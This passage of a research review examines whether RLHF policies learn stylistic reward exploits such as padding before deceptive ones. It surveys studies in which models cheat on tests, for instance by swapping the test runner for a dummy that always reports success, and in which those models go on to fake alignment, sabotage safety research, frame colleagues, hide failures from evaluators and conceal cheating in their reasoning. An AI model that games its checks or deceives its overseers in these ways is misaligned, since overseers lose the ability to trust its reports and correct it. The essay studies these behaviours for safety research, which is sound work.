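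A policy that pads its answers may have learned only the habit, without knowing why padding is rewarded. If it did know, it could generalise in the same way. It could plausibly learn this from public papers, which report that reward models favour long answers, but ordinary pretraining doesn't include half a million documents on the subject. Marks and colleagues also used artificial rewards, leaving out any real reward model because real ones penalise these exploits.

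We can't tell from this experiment whether learning stylistic exploits makes deceptive ones more likely, because the 47 errors used in training included both stylistic and harmful ones. Training on only the stylistic errors and then checking for the others would be a more direct test.

The last column of the table is even evidence against such a step. Example answers raised exploitation by 12 to 14 percentage points, but the model discussed reward-model errors almost as often as before, even though the researchers had removed such admissions from the examples. Admissions became rare only when reinforcement learning penalised them heavily. One of the 47 errors was that reward models supposedly give lower scores to answers that admit to flaws in training, so the researchers rewarded concealment directly. Learning the other exploits had not been enough to produce it.

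Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the procedure on Llama 3.3 70B with the same documents. Training with DPO increased exploitation of both trained and held-out errors, while fine-tuning on only the high-reward answers increased it for the trained errors but reduced it for the held-out ones. The researchers suspect that some examples showed the model not exploiting a held-out error when it could have, which taught it to avoid doing so. If they are right, whether an exploit spreads depends partly on incidental details of the training data.

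The replication was also less successful with errors first introduced in a prompt. After reading an article claiming that reward models score code blocks highly, the Anthropic model unnecessarily put figures about solar panels in a code block. Llama showed only a small effect of this kind, with largely overlapping confidence intervals.

Sheshadri and colleagues found an internal feature that became active when Llama added needless decimals, quoted populations or recommended films, so quite different exploits may share a mechanism. But the documents had grouped those exploits together, and in the original Llama the same feature responded mainly to technical and scientific text. There is no particular reason to expect one feature to link padding with false citations in an ordinary policy.

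### From cheating on tests to wider misbehaviour

The strongest evidence for a causal effect comes from programming tasks. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) trained models in coding environments that Anthropic had used for its own products. Models that learned to cheat on the tests also pretended to be aligned, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety research. Researchers call this spread from a narrow behaviour to broad misbehaviour "emergent misalignment". Preventing the cheating reduced this misalignment, as did more varied safety training and inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt describes cheating as acceptable.

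Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the main result with a control. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and gave it hints about ways to cheat. Misalignment rose as the model began to cheat, and there was no comparable rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat. In one test, which measures deception directly, the model can invent a compliance violation by a human colleague to expand its own trading programme.

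Misalignment depended on how the exploit was presented as well as on the exploit itself. With inoculation prompts, models still learned to cheat but ended up about as misaligned as models that never learned to. Jose and Stastny then tried to get the same protection from synthetic documents that presented cheating as a way to help developers find flaws. The model came to describe cheating favourably, even in debate, yet once it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than cheating models without the documents, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs against 0.25 to 0.36. What a model says about an exploit can therefore be a poor guide to how learning it will affect the model.

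In another run, the documents linked cheating to particular ethical positions previously unrelated to it, and models that learned to cheat then adopted those positions. This supports the idea that when a model learns an exploit, it also takes on whatever it associates with that exploit. Jose and Stastny suggest that the favourable documents failed because the model already associated cheating with misalignment, and breaking an existing association is harder than adding a new one.

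Other teams have found a weaker effect. At the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom tested four open models for *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The models consistently cheated but did not consistently become misaligned. In the runs with synthetic documents, most of the increase in misalignment came from a test in which the model could frame a colleague, which one small model did in 65 per cent of trials. Jose and Stastny note that this team found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting.

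Golechha and colleagues report that a model trained with a KL penalty (coefficient 0.02) learned to cheat while writing in its reasoning that it was solving the problem. Without the penalty, it reasoned openly about cheating and showed more misalignment elsewhere. The penalty seems to have replaced one kind of misleading behaviour with another, at least in these runs.

Yudelson and Ivanov found that learning to cheat on varied programming tasks led to almost no wider misalignment in two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b. Both models discovered exploits on their own during reinforcement learning, and sometimes replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. They also cheated more on some unfamiliar tasks. But they scored close to zero on the six misalignment tests from MacDiarmid and colleagues, except for one that Kimi sometimes failed even before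 training. Telling GPT-OSS during training that cheating was a sign of a broken, misaligned model made no difference to these scores.

Other fine-tuning produced wider misalignment in both models, so they were capable of it. Yudelson and Ivanov's best guess is that reinforcement learning taught the models a set of tricks rather than a general disposition to cheat. They also suggest that synthetic documents may encourage a model to treat all reward hacking as one trait, possibly a malicious one. They acknowledge that their training may have been too weak or too focused on software to produce a broader change.

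*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* offers a possible reason why bad behavior spreads when it does. When a model is fine-tuned on narrowly harmful data, behaving badly in general is a more stable and efficient solution than behaving badly only in the narrow setting. Because that data is already harmful, the finding doesn't show whether harmless padding has the same effect.

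### Would ordinary padding do the same?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether learning a harmless exploit makes a policy more likely to deceive. Researchers could test this by using an ordinary reward model to reward a policy for length or bullet points, then checking whether the policy had become more likely to deceive. Existing studies instead use exploits that are explicit cheating or that the model was taught through documents, prompts or example answers.

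The closest study is Woodruff's *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, which fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that expressed unpopular preferences in music, architecture and other areas. The model then gave misaligned answers 15.9 per cent of the time on a standard set of questions, although nothing in the training data was obviously harmful. Training on popular preferences, expressed just as forcefully, had a notably smaller effect. Unpopular preferences still caused misalignment when the training answers had longer explanations or milder wording.

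So training on harmless content can lead to harmful behaviour, but the popular preferences are the better comparison for padding, because long, well-formatted answers are common and respectable. One commenter on Woodruff's post asked whether the model had become malicious or merely contrary, since harmful opinions tend to be unpopular too. The study also trained the model on example answers, so there was no evaluator error for it to exploit.

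In some models, there is real evidence that learning a recognisable form of cheating makes deceptive exploits more likely, mostly from comparisons with runs that never learned to cheat. Length and formatting exploits are easier to learn, which is enough to explain why they might appear before deceptive ones. Inoculation studies suggest that the harm from an exploit depends on how the model interprets it, and a padded answer looks much like a diligent one. Flattery and false confidence seem more likely than padding to lead to deception, since both are already close to misleading someone.

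Longer answers may contain more false claims simply because they are longer, so an experiment would need to separate this effect from a greater readiness to deceive. Researchers could train one copy of a reference policy with the length-only reward that Singhal and colleagues used, and another with a reward that does not depend on length. They would then train both copies on a reward that favours convincing wrong answers, hold answer length fixed, and record how soon each copy began to mislead.

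A third copy could learn the same padding after reading that graders wrongly favour long answers. If this copy alone misled people sooner, the cause would be its knowledge of the graders' error, not the padding.

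## What follows for a policy that is only partly optimised?

Developers rarely train a policy to the optimum of its objective. They stop after a set number of steps or when a test score stops improving. If policies always learned stylistic exploits first, stopping early might produce a model that is wordy but honest. The most general proof that RLHF can lead to deception concerns the optimum, so it supports much weaker conclusions about a partly optimised policy.

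### Deception at the optimum

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) consider an evaluator who sees only part of what a model did. For example, the model might install software, while the evaluator reads only the log file. The same events always produce the same log, but different events can produce identical logs. The evaluator therefore forms a belief, which assigns a probability to each sequence of events that could have produced the log. This belief doesn't have to be accurate.

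The apparent value of a log is the average value of those possibilities, weighted by the evaluator's belief. The evaluator compares logs using the Bradley–Terry formula, with apparent values in place of true ones. Ordinary RLHF ignores what the evaluator couldn't see, so with unlimited comparisons it learns the apparent value of everything the model might do. The optimal policy is then the one with the highest average apparent value.

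Lang and colleagues then define two kinds of error:

overestimation = max(0, apparent value − true value)

underestimation = max(0, true value − apparent value)

Overestimation and underestimation are both averaged over everything a policy does. A policy shows deceptive inflation, relative to another policy, if its average overestimation and average apparent value are both higher. It shows overjustification, relative to another policy, if its average underestimation and true value are both lower, which means it has given up true value to correct the evaluator's underestimation.

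In one example, a model has to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics cards, and can add a command that discards error messages. An evaluator who rarely suspects this trick will prefer a silent log to one that shows a failure, so the model learns to hide its failures. In the other, it installs a Python library whose installer prints nothing when it succeeds. An evaluator who doubts that silence means success will give more credit to a long, detailed log, even though they would rather not read it.

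The theorem compares a policy that maximises apparent value but not true value with one that maximises true value but not apparent value. Relative to the second policy, the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof uses the fact that overestimation minus underestimation equals apparent value minus true value. This difference is larger for the first policy, because its apparent value is higher and its true value is lower. The first policy must therefore have higher overestimation, which is deceptive inflation, or lower underestimation, which is overjustification.

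The antibiotics example shows both at once. Between the reference policy and the optimum at β = 1, average true quality falls from 8.35 to 7.46, while the hurried reader's average rating rises from 7.05 to 7.14. Average overestimation rises from 0.35 to 0.98, entirely because of the invented trial. Average underestimation falls from 1.65 to 1.30 because the policy less often gives the short correct answer, which the reader underrates.

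The theorem's definitions don't separate verbosity from deception, even though overjustification can take the form of a long log. The long log gives the evaluator accurate information but has a drawback. A padded answer that the evaluator overrates adds to overestimation, so it counts as deceptive inflation, as does the invented trial. The theorem therefore can't show that stylistic exploits come before misleading content.

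### Why the theorem gives no timetable

The theorem compares two finished policies and does not describe the path between them. It sets no minimum size for either error, so a tiny increase in overestimation is enough to satisfy it. It also assumes that the policy maximises apparent value without constraint, whereas RLHF usually includes a KL penalty. Its baseline is the best possible policy, not the model before training, which may already have overstated its successes.

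The proof uses a more general lemma, which applies to any two policies if one has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the other. For example, if apparent value rises and true value falls between steps 500 and 1,000 of a training run, the later checkpoint must show deceptive inflation or overjustification relative to the earlier one.

When apparent and true quality both rise, the lemma doesn't apply, but deceptive inflation is still possible because its definition doesn't require true quality to fall. Suppose apparent quality rises by 2 points and true quality by 1. Overestimation minus underestimation then rises by 1 point. If underestimation falls by less than 1 point, overestimation must rise, so the policy is deceptively inflating its performance even though it has improved.

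Lang and colleagues also construct cases in which RLHF selects the best action but the evaluator overrates it, and cases in which RLHF selects an inferior action that the evaluator underrates. A policy's quality therefore doesn't determine how misleading it is.

The covariance rule implies that how soon each behaviour appears depends on how common it is at the start and how strongly it correlates with reward. The evaluator's beliefs also affect which behaviour the policy adopts. In simulations of the CUDA task, Lang and colleagues varied how strongly the evaluator suspected that a silent log hid an error. The policy switched from hiding errors to installing the software openly at exactly the level of suspicion they had calculated. In further tests, correcting RLHF for what the evaluator couldn't see produced the truly best policy in three of four cases where ordinary RLHF had not. Those tests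 calculated optimal policies directly, so they don't show what happens early in training.

### How average quality rises and falls

Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiments do follow the path, though only for average quality. Their formulas use the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, written d. The original coefficients are α and β, but here they are a and b, since β already stands for the KL coefficient. Gao and colleagues found that the gain in gold reward is approximately

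best-of-n: d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

The coefficients differ between the two methods. Roughly, a measures the initial benefit of optimisation and b measures how fast the reward model's errors reduce it. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and falls to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. The paper acknowledges that the reinforcement learning formula can't be right near d = 0, where it implies an infinite slope.

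The best-of-n formula also implies that a policy at a quarter of the peak's KL divergence has three quarters of the maximum gain. Stopping well before the peak therefore sacrifices little average quality, which is a good reason to stop early whichever exploit comes first.

Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to results for n up to 1,000 and tested it by predicting results up to n = 60,000. Their proxy reward models had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and quality declined more slowly with the larger ones. Policy size mattered less. Gold scores for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence.

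A policy starts exploiting errors in the proxy reward before the gold reward peaks. In the simplest case that Gao and colleagues discuss, the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If the gold reward has a variance of 3 and the noise a variance of 1, each extra point of proxy reward brings 0.75 points of gold reward on average. Noise therefore accounts for a quarter of the apparent improvement at every stage, even though the gold reward never falls.

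They attribute the eventual decline mainly to the policy producing answers unlike those the reward model learned from. In their example, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the reward model keeps favouring length beyond the point where it helps. In other experiments, they had seen policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

A later test asks how the amount of preference data limits useful optimisation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, model the quality of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They prove that the average gain in quality can't exceed

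σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The minimum appears because either K or M can be the limiting factor. If K is small, the policy can't move far enough to use the information in the comparisons, and if M is small, there are too few comparisons to identify answers good enough to justify moving further.

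Aouad and colleagues tested the relationship with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. A formula of this form accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation. The useful KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling them adds about 0.7 nats. A stopping point that worked for one reward model can therefore be too late for another trained on fewer comparisons.

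The bound levels off instead of falling, so it describes the improvement that the data can support but not the damage from optimising further. Aouad and colleagues note that in 2024 Rafailov and others also found a rise and fall for methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

These curves don't distinguish padding from false evidence. Gao and colleagues also caution that their models were too weak to manipulate the reward actively, and that such manipulation may bring abrupt changes that break the trends they measured. A smooth curve from weaker models therefore gives limited reassurance about stronger ones.

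### Stopping at the best average quality

Developers might choose the checkpoint with the highest average quality and hope that misleading behaviour begins only afterwards. An invented example shows why it may not. Suppose 60 per cent of the reference policy's answers are honest but mediocre, with a quality of 4 and a reward of 0. Another 38 per cent are honest and good, with a quality of 8 and a reward of 1. The other 2 per cent are misleading, with a quality of 0 and a reward of 1.5. The formula for the optimal policy gives these results as the tilt strength t increases:

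| Tilt strength t | Mediocre answers | Good answers | Misleading answers | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 38% | 2% | 5.4 |
| 1 | 35% | 60% | 5% | 6.2 |
| 2.1 | 14% | 74% | 11% | 6.5 |
| 3 | 6% | 76% | 18% | 6.3 |
| 5 | 1% | 61% | 39% | 4.9 |

Average quality peaks near t = 2.1, when misleading answers are more than five times as common as at the start. The average rises despite this increase because optimisation has also replaced many mediocre answers with good ones. A developer who could measure true quality perfectly and stopped at the peak would still release a policy that misleads in one answer out of nine.

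A partly optimised policy can already be past the peak in average quality. If the training objective had its optimum at t = 5, a policy at t = 3 would be only partly optimised but would already have passed that peak.

Early stopping can work. In Beigi and colleagues' programming run, the pass rate on the complete tests peaked well before sustained hacking began, so stopping at the peak would have avoided the hacking, though not necessarily the narrow programs that became common earlier. The developers would have needed the complete tests to find the peak. Human approval would be a poor substitute for those tests wherever people accept more wrong answers as training continues.

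A limit on KL divergence doesn't solve this either, because a rare exploit can become more common while barely changing the divergence. In the table, quality peaks when the policy is only about 0.5 nats from its reference.

A more cautious rule would stop training when either average quality or the rate of misleading answers crosses a preset limit. In the example, a 5 per cent limit on misleading answers would end training just before t = 1, with quality only about 0.4 points below its peak. The rule only works if someone can recognise a misleading answer, which is hard in the same cases where evaluators make mistakes.

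### Can verbosity show how far optimisation has gone?

If a developer has only a finished model, and it writes too much but seldom seems to deceive, they can't conclude that optimisation stopped at an early, stylistic stage. The extra length depends on both the strength of the evaluator's bias and the amount of optimisation, and the answers alone don't show how much each contributed.

Suppose one reward model adds 1 point for each standard deviation of length and another adds 0.25 points. A policy at t = 1 under the first and a policy at t = 4 under the second will both write answers one standard deviation longer than the reference policy's. Suppose both reward models also add 2 points for invented evidence, which appears in 1 per cent of the reference policy's answers, independently of length. That share rises to 7 per cent in the first policy and 97 per cent in the second, even though their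 answers are equally long on average.

Length becomes even less informative once answers reach the maximum length, as they nearly did in Singhal and colleagues' Stack experiments. Extra words aren't evidence of an evaluator error if they are useful or result from how the training loss is averaged.

Deception that is rare now can still become common with further optimisation. If a check of 1,000 answers finds no invented evidence, we can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is no higher than about 0.3 per cent. But if the rate is 0.3 per cent and invented evidence earns 2 extra points, increasing the tilt strength by 3 would raise the rate to 55 per cent. The rate can even fall before it rises, as in the earlier example where most attempts to mislead fail but a few earn very high scores.

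To forecast whether further training will make misleading answers more common, developers would need to know how the reward model scores them as well as how often the policy gives them now. They could deliberately write convincing wrong answers and compare their scores with those of correct ones. If the wrong answers consistently score lower, a low current rate of misleading answers is more reassuring. If they score higher, the rate may be low only because the policy hasn't yet produced enough of them for training to reinforce.

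The starting point also matters because, under the formula for the optimum, successive rounds of optimisation add up. If a policy trained at t = 0.5 becomes the reference for another round with the same reward and t, the result is the policy that a single round at t = 1 would produce.

In the earlier case, where the reward is 0.5 per standard deviation of length and 2 for invented evidence, one round at t = 0.5 raises the share of answers containing invented evidence from 1 per cent to 2.7 per cent. Four such rounds raise it to 36 per cent. The last round moves the policy only about 0.13 nats from that round's reference, so a developer who looked only at that round would call the policy lightly optimised, although it is now about 1.5 nats from the original.

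Developers often train a new reward model between rounds. This gives mistakes peculiar to one reward model less chance to accumulate, but mistakes that the labellers keep making can persist. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a total distance d into k rounds with fresh reward models adds b · d · log k to the gold reward, assuming that the coefficients stay constant and the distances add. Because the gold reward stands for the labellers' judgement, this gain offers no protection against the labellers' own errors.

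Earlier rounds of training can matter a great deal. The policy trained by Beigi and colleagues, for example, returned to an old exploit much faster than it had first learned it. A model can be close to its latest reference policy and still carry habits from every earlier round, so "partly optimised" has a clear meaning only relative to a stated reference policy and reward.

### Does removing one exploit bring on the next?

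Even if length is the easiest exploit, removing the reward for it doesn't necessarily push the policy towards something worse. In the earlier example, the reward is 0.5 for length and 2 for invented evidence. At t = 1, about 7 per cent of answers contain invented evidence and the policy is 0.20 nats from its reference. If the developers remove the bonus for length and keep t = 1, the share of answers with invented evidence stays at about 7 per cent, because the two features are independent and the optimum adjusts each separately.

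The result changes if the developers optimise harder to compensate. If they continue until the policy is again 0.20 nats from the reference, invented evidence reaches 12 per cent of answers. If they continue until the reward has risen as much as before, the share reaches 19 per cent. Removing one exploit can therefore lead to another when training aims for a fixed divergence or a fixed gain in reward.

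Penalising only one feature can also change others that occur with it. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show this with a reward that sums several features. By the covariance rule, a bonus for length also affects whatever tends to accompany length, and removing the bonus removes that effect too.

Removing the length bonus lowers accuracy if the reference policy's longer answers tend to be more accurate, and makes answers sound more confident if its shorter ones tend to sound that way. The same corrected reward model can therefore work well with one reference policy and badly with another.

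One test of a length penalty trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, with GRPO for 600 steps. The reward was a public reward model's score minus λ points for every 100 tokens. λ was set to 0, 4 or 8, and each setting was run with four random seeds. The table compares the runs without a penalty (λ = 0) with those under the strongest one (λ = 8).

| | No penalty (λ = 0) | Strongest penalty (λ = 8) |
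|---|---|---|
| Mean answer length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Mean stated confidence (0 to 1) | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

TriviaQA is a set of general-knowledge questions that the model answers in its own words. An AUROC of 0.5 would mean that the model's confidence didn't indicate whether an answer was right. Under the penalty, the model became more confident while giving fewer correct answers, and its confidence became a worse guide to which answers were correct. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, so developers who checked only length and MMLU would have thought the penalty had worked.

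Without the penalty, confidence, AUROC and TriviaQA accuracy all stayed at the original model's level, so the penalty caused the changes rather than preference training alone. Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as optimisation pressure moving from length to confidence. They suggest that penalising length discourages hedging, and that reward models score answers without hedges as more confident.

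Correlation between the features could produce the same pattern without any optimisation pressure moving from one to another. Shorter answers leave less room to express doubt or work things out, so confidence could rise and accuracy fall even if the reward model did not reward confidence. The size of the length penalty was also fixed in advance, not matched to the reward model's length bias, so it may have removed useful words along with the padding. A run with the same length limit but no reward model would help separate these explanations.

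The experiment doesn't show a move from style to deception. A higher confidence rating may be only a change of tone, and the researchers found no significant change in how often the model gave way on a test of sycophancy. But the result is worrying even without deception, because a reader who relied on the stated confidence would be misled more often.

In other settings, a penalty on length could favour sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit users who had described a personal conflict and whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. After adjusting for the model and the prompt, they found that answers taking the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. However, the association disappeared when the models gave only a yes-or-no verdict.

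A correction can also look successful on existing answers and fail once optimisation begins. One method for removing length bias reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across five reward models. That figure pools answers to different prompts, whereas best-of-n sampling chooses among answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four most advanced reward models ended up favouring shorter answers, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before the correction. On a set of mathematics problems, best-of-n accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points for one reward model.

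Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published attempts to correct such biases, and none reported enough to show that it had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere. They advise developers to optimise a policy against the corrected reward, by best-of-n or a short training run, and measure the new policy's answers. Developers should track at least length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness, and repeat the test with at least two different starting models.

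A clean result covers only the listed features, as the paper acknowledges. When Baldo and colleagues retrained their reward model against the habits they had logged, the next policy exploited it in mostly new ways. Developers who want to know whether deception has replaced padding would also have to check the policy's claims and citations, because a short, modest and impartial answer can still contain an invented clinical trial.
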